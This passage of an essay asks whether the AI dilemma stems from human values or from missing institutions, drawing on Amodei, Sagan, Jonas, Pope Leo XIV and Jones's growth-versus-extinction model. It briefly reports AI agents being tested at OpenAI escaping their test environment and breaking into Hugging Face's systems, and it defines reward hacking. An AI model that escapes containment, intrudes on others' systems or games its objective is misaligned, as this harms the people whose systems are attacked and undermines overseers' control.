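# Is the AI dilemma a problem of values or of institutions, and what follows for policy?

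## What is the AI dilemma, and what kinds of problem could it be?

The AI dilemma is the choice of whether to build artificial intelligence that may bring both very large benefits and catastrophe, and if so, how fast and on what terms. Companies and governments already face this choice because AI systems are improving month by month. People who agree that the choice is hard disagree about why. Some blame human priorities, or a lack of wisdom about how to use so much power. Others think that most people want a safe outcome but lack the rules and agreements to get one.

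In late 2026 the most advanced AI models work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model writes software, runs it and corrects its mistakes for hours at a stretch. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this by a "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model completes half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful,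 Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Many researchers add existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They connect it mainly with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

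The gains and dangers of AI come from the same abilities. An agent that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and thieves who want to exploit them. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* summarises a discussion in which the computer scientist Diyi Yang noted that hundreds of these agents worked together over an extended period. A laboratory would want the same persistence and teamwork from agents searching for a new drug. The economist Charles Jones makes the more general point that the world in which AI raises living standards most is also the world in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival.

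In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the AI dilemma as a choice between two bad options: not building the technology, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

Since 2023, "the AI dilemma" has referred to both a problem of coordination and a problem of weighing benefits against risks, and the two call for different solutions. In March of that year, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin 2023). They described companies racing to release their products, and said none of them could stop the race alone. They spent little time on how much risk would be worth taking. That November, Jones (2023) published an economics paper with the same title, in which he asked under what conditions "we" should continue with rapid progress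 and under what conditions we should stop. Jones's "we" is a single decision-maker who weighs growth against extinction and has no rivals.

### Two views, with three claims in each

On the *values view*, the main obstacle is what people want, care about and put first, or their lack of wisdom about it. Wisdom here means good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing and when to hold back. It differs from skill in achieving goals, since a person or company can be very good at achieving foolish ones.

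The *institutions view* is that the main obstacle is missing or badly designed rules, organisations and agreements. An institution here means a lasting set of rules, with some means of upholding them, that shapes what people and organisations do. Examples include a treaty with inspectors and a licensing law.

Both positions combine claims about what causes the danger, which remedy is scarcest, and who should act.

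| | Values view | Institutions view |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the danger | People want the wrong things, rank them badly, or do not know what they ought to want | Competition and weak rules push people into risks that few of them want |
| Scarcest remedy | Reflection and good judgement about ends | Rules, monitoring and agreements that hold |
| Who should act | Those who build and direct AI, and the public, by changing what they put first | Legislators, regulators and negotiating governments, or firms acting jointly |

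Someone can trace the dilemma to values and still propose institutional remedies. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that leading thinkers still disagree about consciousness, agency and the grounds of dignity, and that sharper definitions will not make them converge. Because these questions will stay open, he wants rules that are easy to correct: laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory reviews and audits, and clear duties for whoever develops, deploys or operates a system. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) also place the cause partly in values and propose governance as the remedy. They argue that societies have survived with inconsistent values and inconsistent governance because things moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and that AI removes that margin.

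The claim about who should act can be separated just as easily. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports three views on the matter. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wants competitors to examine one another's models before release because, he argues, few government officials understand the technology well enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Satya Nadella of Microsoft objects to control by "a handful of entities". All three men want some kind of institution, but they differ on who should run it.

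President Trump offers a values-view remedy even though he does not think the danger is serious. He responded to the push for regulation by saying that all the United States needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports. This replaces rules with one person's judgement.

### When nobody can stop alone

Most versions of the institutions view rest on the idea of a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two bakers on the same street might both like to have Sundays off. If only one opens on Sunday, that baker takes the other's customers. If both are open, whichever one closes will lose customers to the other. Each baker therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does, so both open. The town eats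 no more bread than before, so the bakers sell the same number of loaves over seven days instead of six, and neither has Sunday off.

A baker who closes alone on principle only loses trade. A by-law that closes both shops leaves both bakers better off without requiring either to become a better person.

Harris and Raskin apply the same reasoning to technology. They argue that an invention that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy without coordination. In 2023 they wanted AI released to the public more slowly but were content for research to continue. By 2026 the concern extended to the research itself. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the point at which AI takes over AI research and progress may become too fast for humans to control. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense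 pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The AI companies could in principle slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles that September: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China. A firm that fears its rivals is in the bakers' position, but a government that simply wants to win is not, because a by-law would take away something it values.

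### Beliefs, and the engineering

Two people with identical values can still disagree about how fast to develop AI. If one thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand and the other thinks it is one in five, they will vote for different policies, though neither is more selfish or less wise. In one version of Jones's model, the same preferences justify using AI for forty years if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, but shutting it down immediately if the risk is 2%.

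Real disagreements about the facts are at least that wide. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that unless someone deliberately slows AI development, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than all its human ones. They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Eleven days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths projected from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than those Google saw.

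Others doubt that rapid advances in AI will change society just as rapidly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations do, which is slowly. Someone who agrees will see less reason to slow the technology and more reason to prepare hospitals, courts and power grids for it.

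Two people who differ only in their beliefs would agree if both could see how things turn out, but a dispute about values could continue however much evidence they had. In practice, the two kinds of dispute are hard to distinguish because people tend to believe what suits them. An executive whose fortune depends on rapid progress has a reason to think the danger is small, and a researcher whose career depends on the danger has a reason to think it is large.

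One difficulty is technical and belongs to neither view. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims it is meant to pursue, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. One familiar failure is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that meets the literal terms of its objective but misses the purpose. Wiser leaders would still not know how to prevent this, and a treaty would not provide a method. Even a perfect engineering solution would only make each AI system do what its owner intends. Those intentions could still be bad, and the owners could still be racing one another.

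The technical problem affects how much the other two matter. If alignment were easy, a race would compromise safety less and the case for slowing down would weaken, although misuse would remain a risk. If alignment is very hard, a pact would have to delay development by years rather than months. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one of several defences, and call society's resilience to harm the most neglected.

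### The agreement test

A thought experiment, called here the *agreement test*, helps to tell these problems apart. Suppose the parties could sign a pact to slow down, and each was certain that all the others would keep it. Would they sign? This certainty removes the fear of being cheated, so any refusal must have another reason.

If the parties would sign an enforceable agreement, they want the same thing but lack the institutions to hold one another to it. If a party would refuse because it weighs the outcomes differently, for example because it values victory over a rival more than a lower chance of disaster, the parties differ in their values. If it would refuse because it thinks the danger is small, they differ in their beliefs.

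The bakers show the difference. Two who both want Sundays off will immediately sign an agreement to close. One who prefers the money to the rest may refuse, and no inspector can change that preference. Another may refuse because he believes people out on Sundays buy cakes they would never buy on a Monday, and a month's sales would show whether he is right.

In September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all spoke in favour of a coordinated slowdown and seemed ready to sign a pact. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown. Huamani reports that Zuckerberg believes each laboratory already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and faces heavy liability if it does not. On its face, this is a difference of belief about whether the danger is under control without a pact.

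Trump's refusal is harder to classify because he gave two different kinds of reason. In one conversation with reporters, he said that fears about AI resemble other "hoaxes", which is a belief, and that the United States is "leading China by a lot" and should stay ahead, which is a priority (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). To find out which reason explains his refusal, someone would have to persuade him that the danger is real and see whether he still refused.

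Whether governments would sign a pact also depends on its terms. Among possible agreements between rival powers, Amodei considers a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons the most feasible. He thinks shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. A government might sign the ban and reject the speed limit.

What people say about a hypothetical pact is weak evidence. Someone who expects the pact to fail can support it without giving anything up, and a leading firm may favor a freeze because it would preserve its lead. When these statements appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for prudence can help with investors and regulators. OpenAI then postponed its sale, citing its safety work. Actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight. Anthropic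 promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops without waiting for its competitors. That promise is more informative than an essay, though it requires a much smaller sacrifice than a slowdown would.

Firms and governments are also made up of people who can disagree. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, two months before Zuckerberg came out against a coordinated slowdown. Some members of the US Congress wanted to slow AI down, but the president refused. Whether "Meta" or "the United States" would sign therefore means whether the person who makes the final decision would sign, and who that person is depends on institutions.

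The most serious gap in the test is that it detects disagreement but not a mistake that everyone shares. If all the parties have the wrong priorities, they might unanimously reject a slowdown, or they might sign an agreement to slow down and waste the time it gives them. Amodei asks for a slower pace and adds in the next sentence that people must use the extra time wisely, which no agreement can guarantee.

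## Why do some say that humanity has more power than wisdom?

Some writers doubt that people would use any extra time well, because they think humanity has more power than wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave this idea its best-known wording in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Many dangers come from science and technology, he wrote, but more fundamentally humans "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The argument has four steps:

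1. Technology multiplies the effects of people's choices.
2. People's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing does not grow at the same rate.
3. Past a certain level of power, a single bad choice is permanent.
4. Therefore what humanity lacks most is judgement, rather than capability or regulation.

Only the fourth step makes this an argument for the values view, because someone could accept the first three and conclude that the world needs inspectors.

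### Do the steps hold?

Few people dispute that technology multiplies the effects of choices. In 1945 one bomb destroyed Hiroshima. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful could now be built.

AI may give the most new power to the people least fit to have it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei points out that skill and malice have rarely gone together. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill at random lacks the training. An AI system that coached the loner through every stage would break that pattern without changing anyone's values.

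AI could be dangerous even if it obeys people. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, and that the debate about whether it would escape control has distracted people from this. That power also has good uses, so the harm will not necessarily outweigh the good. Amodei worries most about biology because he thinks defence is especially difficult there.

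The claim that judgement grows more slowly is harder to test, because wisdom, unlike computing power, has no unit of measurement. The claim rests on individual cases. Pope Leo XIV gives one in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), published in May 2026. Catholic News Service's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love in the digital world* (2026) reports that he asked pardon for the Church's long tolerance of slavery. He wrote that the Church had always affirmed human dignity, yet took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was wholly incompatible with its teaching. A sound principle can evidently go unapplied for a long time. But slavery also made slave owners rich, and people who profit from a practice have a reason not to think hard about it, so the delay may have been due as much to self-interest as to poor judgement.

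AI leaves much less time for delay. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows 64-fold in the two years that a legislature might spend on a law. But a slow legislature is a different problem from an unwise public. Leo means both when he writes that "awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions" develop more slowly than technology.

AI might also help humanity's judgement catch up with its power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI that could replace human researchers might compress decades of intellectual as well as technological development into years or months, and might bring better tools for coordination and government. So far AI seems to help technology more than judgement, because models are better at writing software than at assessing philosophical arguments. A few philosophers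 would rather try to make humans themselves more moral, using drugs or genetic changes.

Whether a single mistake can be permanent depends on how far its effects reach. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout killed people (how many is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Humanity recovered from that mistake, but a similar one with a more far-reaching technology might leave nobody to learn from it. Although better judgement about ends would not have corrected the physics, a stronger habit of holding back from what one does not understand might have saved the people downwind.

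Besides extinction, another permanent outcome is *lock-in*, in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. For example, a dictator whose soldiers and police were all obedient machines would no longer have to fear a mutiny.

One wise decision would not be enough, because the risk of disaster returns every year. If the chance of a permanent disaster is *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century if the yearly risk were 1%, and a 90% chance if it were 0.1%. A civilisation that keeps its dangerous powers therefore has to reduce the yearly risk and keep it low for as long as it wants to last.

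We cannot learn from history how likely such a disaster is, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would not be around to record it. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan hoped that astronomy could help. A single radio message from another star would prove that a civilisation can survive "technological adolescence", his term for the dangerous period humanity is now passing through, but we would still not know how many others had failed.

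Even if all this is right, the conclusion does not follow. Wiser people could lower the yearly risk, but so could rules that limit the damage an unwise person can do. Missile crews work under a rule that nobody can launch a weapon alone, so safety does not depend on every officer being level-headed. The fourth step follows only if rules fail without good judgement behind them. The writers who developed the argument gave different reasons for thinking they do, and most eventually called for institutions as well.

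### From the atomic bomb to AI

The German Catholic theologian Romano Guardini wrote *The End of the Modern World* (1950) and *Power and Responsibility* (1951) after two world wars, according to The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*. In passages from the second book, excerpted in Oasis' *Power as Obedience*, he observes that modern people use power ever more completely but prefer not to acknowledge it, calling it "utility", "welfare" or "progress". As a result, they govern without developing an ethos of government. His most telling example is the anonymous business corporation.

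Guardini's remedy was religious. He thought humans hold power on loan from God and must answer for it. Readers who do not share his faith can still accept his observation that thousands of people in a corporation can each do a reasonable job while none feels responsible for what the company does. But a corporation is an institution, so his example suggests that a badly designed institution can produce the lack of wisdom he complained of.

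Russell and Einstein wrote that people had to "learn to think in a new way". They wanted governments to ask how to prevent a war that everyone would lose, instead of how their own side could win. They did not trust a ban on hydrogen bombs, because both sides would start making them as soon as war broke out, for fear that the other would do so first. They thought that only abolishing war would be enough, and that this would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

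The authors hoped a change of outlook would solve this collective action problem. They still welcomed a ban as a first step, since it would reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. Later readers have stressed different parts of the text. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* emphasises the new way of thinking, while the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* notes how quickly the authors moved from utopian hopes to a moderate appeal to governments.

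In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the older ethics no longer sufficed. He said that justice, charity and honesty still work between neighbours, but that modern technology has created actions on a scale that the old rules never had to cover. He thought that decisions about such actions call for supreme wisdom, which nobody has. Worse, he wrote, "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least," because his contemporaries doubted that there was any objective good for wisdom to be about.

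Jonas's later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (in English, 1984) starts from the thesis that the promises of technology have turned into a threat, as Berdinesen (2023) explains in an essay of the same title. The book advises people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life, and to give more weight to the bad forecast when forecasts conflict. This advice doesn't require supreme wisdom, because people can follow it without knowing what the best future looks like.

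Sagan considered giving up advanced technology but rejected the idea. Somebody would have to enforce it, and giving an elite that much control would invite abuse and eventually rebellion. He imagined many worlds facing the same trial, with the survivors being those that "place limits on what may and what must not be done". He expected the necessary changes to involve government, industry and economics as well as ethics and religion. He also wanted people to settle other planets. Settlers would be no wiser than anyone else, but a catastrophe on one world would no longer wipe out the species. Settling other planets therefore targets the third step of the argument by making mistakes survivable. It might work less well against a superintelligence, which could follow the settlers.

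The philosopher Toby Ord made the argument central to the study of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020) he dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in July 1945 and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, which is his considered judgement rather than a measurement. He thinks humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight. Of these, the institutions view would put coordination first. Once the immediate danger has passed, he wants humanity to undertake a *long reflection* to work out what to aim at before taking irreversible steps.

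Tristan Harris, whose 2023 talk described AI companies in a race, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on civilisational risk, often argue together that godlike power requires godlike wisdom. Schmachtenberger argues that people have always competed by harming rivals or using up shared resources, and that the world could absorb the damage while their tools were weak, but that exponentially improving technology makes the damage too great to absorb. Harris likes to quote the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that humans have Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. On this view, old institutions are as much to blame as old emotions.

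### What *Magnifica Humanitas* adds

Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one plan built a tower to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gave each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild. The builders of Babel were skilled, but Leo objects that they were proud and left no room for difference.

In paragraphs 92 to 94 he comes close to a pure values view. Following Pope Francis, he warns of a "technocratic paradigm", the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal and public decisions. He quotes Guardini's remark that "Contemporary man has not been trained to use power well." He also repeats Pope Paul VI's warning that technical and economic progress without moral and social progress will eventually turn against humanity.

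In paragraph 95, Leo writes that large companies, more often than states, control the platforms, data and computing power, and he argues that power in so few hands tends to escape public oversight. This narrows the question of wisdom largely to the people in charge of these companies, because the poor judgement of someone who runs a leading AI company can do far more damage than the same poor judgement in one of its customers.

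He argues that neither abstract ethics nor regulation alone is enough. In paragraph 106 he writes that "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", and asks for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He is replying to companies that publish ethical principles and carry on as before. In paragraph 110 he says of AI that "merely regulating it is insufficient; it must be disarmed", which looks hard to reconcile with his call for laws. But here he is replying to legislators who think licences and audits will settle the matter while companies and countries are still racing for dominance.

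Leo uses "disarming" AI to mean freeing it from the mentality of armed competition, whether military, commercial or intellectual. He also wants people to stop assuming that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and to free the technology from monopolies. This requires a change in values, so that people give up the wish to dominate, and a competition authority to break up monopolies.

Like Russell and Einstein, Leo wants to remove the motive for the contest because rules alone will not restrain it. He also faces the same difficulty they did. Paragraph 110 gives a government no way to know whether its rivals have also given up the race, and a government that doesn't know may keep racing whatever its values.

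He does not expect alignment to solve the problem either. In paragraph 107, he writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. That leaves open who should decide. He wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

Leo also rejects the choice between conscience and institutions. In paragraph 123 he lists the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery, the United Nations and the 1951 Refugee Convention as cases where the desire for good took the form of laws, institutions and practices. He writes that abolition changed the law and was also "a transformation of conscience". Anyone who cites him for the claim that judgement is scarce and regulation is not leaves out this part of his argument.

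### Is general AI the wrong goal?

Leo accepts AI as a potentially valuable tool and asks who controls it and for what purpose. In *AGI*, the philosopher and chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson (2026) objects to the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Several leading companies are openly trying to build it, and they say that safety depends on giving AI the right goals. Rowson argues that the decision to build AGI is also a choice of goal for AI, and a bad one, so people have failed at the same skill they hope to teach machines.

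His reason is that most of the world's major problems, with the possible exception of medicine, come from delusion, perverse incentives, greed, warmongering, status-seeking and spiritual confusion rather than from too little intelligence. He expects general intelligence to amplify these faults more than it corrects them.

Rowson also doubts that alignment can protect people from systems that change so fast and are so good at getting around obstacles. He compares the AI companies' plans to the old joke "If we had ham, we could have ham and eggs, if we had eggs," because the companies promise safe AGI based on an alignment method they do not have.

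If Rowson is right that AGI is the wrong goal, the agreement test cannot detect the mistake, because the laboratories share it. Laboratories that kept a pact to slow down would still build AGI, some years later.

Rowson's argument about the causes of problems is weaker. A drought does not come from a lack of intelligence, but engineers can still bring water. Greed may keep a coal plant open, but a cheaper source of power could close it without making the owner less greedy. The exception for medicine is large, given the cures that Amodei expects from AI. And better rules are supposed to fix perverse incentives, which Rowson lists as one of the causes.

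### Amodei's adolescence

Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Sagan wrote of humans becoming wise, but Amodei asks whether "our social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. While maturity in a person can mean good judgement, a political system is mature if it can detect a danger and act on it in time, and this sense of maturity is much closer to the institutions view.

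He therefore wants governments to begin with limited rules, above all laws requiring leading AI companies to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find. He supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He thinks stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence, because regulation burdens people who doubt the danger and might be right. He adds that Anthropic's own voluntary rules often drew distinctions that seemed important at the time but silly later.

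In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed denying those countries advanced chips, so that democracies could use a few years' lead to build AI more carefully. By September he was supporting a coordinated slowdown. This was consistent with the essay, which had allowed for much stronger measures if the evidence of danger grew.

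Rowson and Amodei disagree about whether AGI is a choice. Amodei calls the coming trial "inevitable" and thinks the invention of the transistor probably made it so. If he is right, nobody chose the goal, and there is little point in calling the choice unwise. But a belief in inevitability is convenient for someone who runs one of the AI companies, and it can be self-fulfilling, because people who think they cannot stop something will not try.

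Amodei's essay discusses transparency laws, but it ends by saying that humanity's survival will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". Adopting such laws also depends on character. He describes AI as so valuable a prize that the money behind it makes even simple safety measures hard to adopt. Somebody has to vote for those measures against their own interest, which Amodei says will take courage.

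### Vagueness, agency and the historical record

A common complaint about all these writers is that "wisdom" is too vague to guide anyone. The philosopher R. J. Snell makes a version of it in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). He is responding to Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who hopes that philosophy can find a course between those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it, with reason as a neutral judge. Snell replies that logic can find the means to a goal but cannot show which goals are good. To decide that, he argues, people need a substantial account of what a good human life is. He recommends Aristotle's, but admits that many people will not accept it.

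That makes wisdom more definite but harder to agree on. Jonas's advice to avoid what might end human life needs much less agreement, since Aristotelians, Catholics and atheists can all follow it. It works best when only one option could be disastrous. In the AI dilemma as Amodei describes it, both options could be, and a rule against permanent disasters does not settle how to choose between them.

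Leo's criteria are more specific. In paragraph 104 he condemns systems that treat some lives as less worthy or exclude people without any way to appeal. A bank could already apply these criteria to software that refuses loans. But they would not help an AI company decide whether to train its next model this year or in three years, and much of the AI dilemma is about decisions of that kind.

Another objection is that humanity cannot be wise because it is not an agent. It has no mind to deliberate with and no way to act on a decision. Russell and Einstein partly conceded this when they wrote that the word "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and that people scarcely grasp that they and their children are in danger.

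The simplest reply is that "humanity" is shorthand for the people who hold the power. Leo asks who they are, and observes that private companies now drive developments that states used to direct. On this reading, the claim is that a few hundred executives, investors and officials lack the judgement their positions demand. That is clear enough to argue about, and it raises the question of how such people get and keep their positions.

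A better reply is that some groups are agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies and states can form judgements and act on them if they have suitable procedures. They also show how much a group's judgements depend on the procedure it uses. Suppose three directors agree that their company should release a model only if its tests are adequate and its safeguards will hold.

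| | Are the tests adequate? | Will the safeguards hold? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board releases the model if it votes on the two questions and lets the decision follow from the answers, but not if it votes directly on the release. The directors hold the same opinions in both cases, and each director's opinions are consistent. Whether this company acts cautiously therefore depends on its voting rule as well as on its directors. Humanity as a whole has no such rule, and giving it one would mean building an institution.

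The hardest objection to answer is that appeals to wisdom have no record of stopping a technology. Governments went on building hydrogen bombs after 1955. The world still had some 50,000 nuclear weapons when Sagan recorded the remarks that appear in *Our Technological Adolescence* for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*. In a 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for people to give up whole areas of dangerous technology. Amodei read and admired the essay when it came out, and later founded an AI company.

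Scientists have occasionally shown restraint with a powerful new technology. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and the pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. But the biologists were a small group who knew one another, and no large industry yet depended on their work, whereas AI companies have investors who expect a return.

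Most of the writers discussed here were not trying to stop a technology. Sagan and Amodei both reject that aim, so the objection counts mainly against Joy and Rowson. The others can point to more indirect effects. The manifesto led to a conference of scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, and then to a lasting organisation, the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. By the time of Sagan's anniversary remarks, governments had begun to reduce their arsenals. It is impossible to say how much the scientists contributed to this, because the Cold War was ending at the same time.

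In the same remarks, Sagan complained that the world's steps to protect the ozone layer were too small and too slow. Governments then repeatedly tightened the 1987 Montreal Protocol until they had phased out nearly all the chemicals that deplete ozone. Scientists' warnings started the process, but the treaty bound every producer, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

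## How much does the right speed depend on what one values?

Even if a treaty bound every AI developer, its members would have to decide how fast to let AI develop. Suppose one person made that choice for the whole world, with no rivals and no fear of cheating, so that no institution was missing. The choice would still depend on how much this person valued extra wealth, longer lives and people not yet born, and on how dangerous they believed AI to be.

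Jones's model has a decision-maker like this, and so does a newer one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but their results are very different. On one set of assumptions, Jones finds that a 5% risk of extinction is slightly too high to accept in exchange for a permanent economic boom. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from a calculation in which launching superintelligence lengthens the average life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%. Much of the gap arises because Jones starts by measuring AI's benefit in consumption, while Bostrom starts by measuring it in years of life.

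### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simpler model, the only decision is how long to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, so after *T* years it rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀ exp(*gT*). Running the AI also carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone, so the world survives *T* years with probability exp(−δ*T*). After that, growth stops, and the survivors consume the same amount for ever. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

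The decision-maker wants the highest expected utility. Utility, *u*(*c*), is a measure of how good a year of life is for someone who consumes *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the AI a little longer raises consumption by *gc*, and each extra unit of consumption is worth *u*′(*c*), so the gain is *g* × *u*′(*c*)*c*. The cost is the risk of losing everything, δ × *u*(*c*). AI should run until the two are equal, which happens when

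*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones divides a typical American figure of $250,000 for a year of life by average consumption of about $40,000, which gives roughly 6.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/δ is 10, and AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption, up from six. How long that takes depends on their *risk aversion*, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

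When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If consumption today is 1, then *v*(*c*) = 6 + log *c*, which reaches 10 when log *c* = 4. Consumption must rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so this decision-maker accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

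When γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, and utility never rises above a ceiling. *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%, so AI runs for four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted | Years of AI if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
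| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

Economists disagree about the value of γ. The blogger harsimony (2024) says in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that studies of people's behaviour find a value of around 1.5. With that value, Jones's equations give about eight years of AI and a risk of 8%.

The last column of the table is all zeros because *g*/δ is only 5 when the yearly risk is 2%, and a year of life is worth more than that whatever γ is. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones chose 1% and 2% only as illustrations, and nobody can measure the danger of AI precisely enough to tell them apart.

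In this model, γ determines how long to run AI but not whether to start it. That decision depends on beliefs about growth and danger, and on the value of a year of life today, which rises with income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption and would start AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse any yearly risk above 0.8%.

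The people who build AI may not share the average person's attitude to risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones suggests that entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk may take gambles that most people would refuse. He cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

### Longer lives

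In Jones's second model, adopting AI is a single gamble. It immediately kills everyone with probability δ. If people survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Other causes kill 1% of people a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones works out the highest δ at which the gamble is still worth taking.

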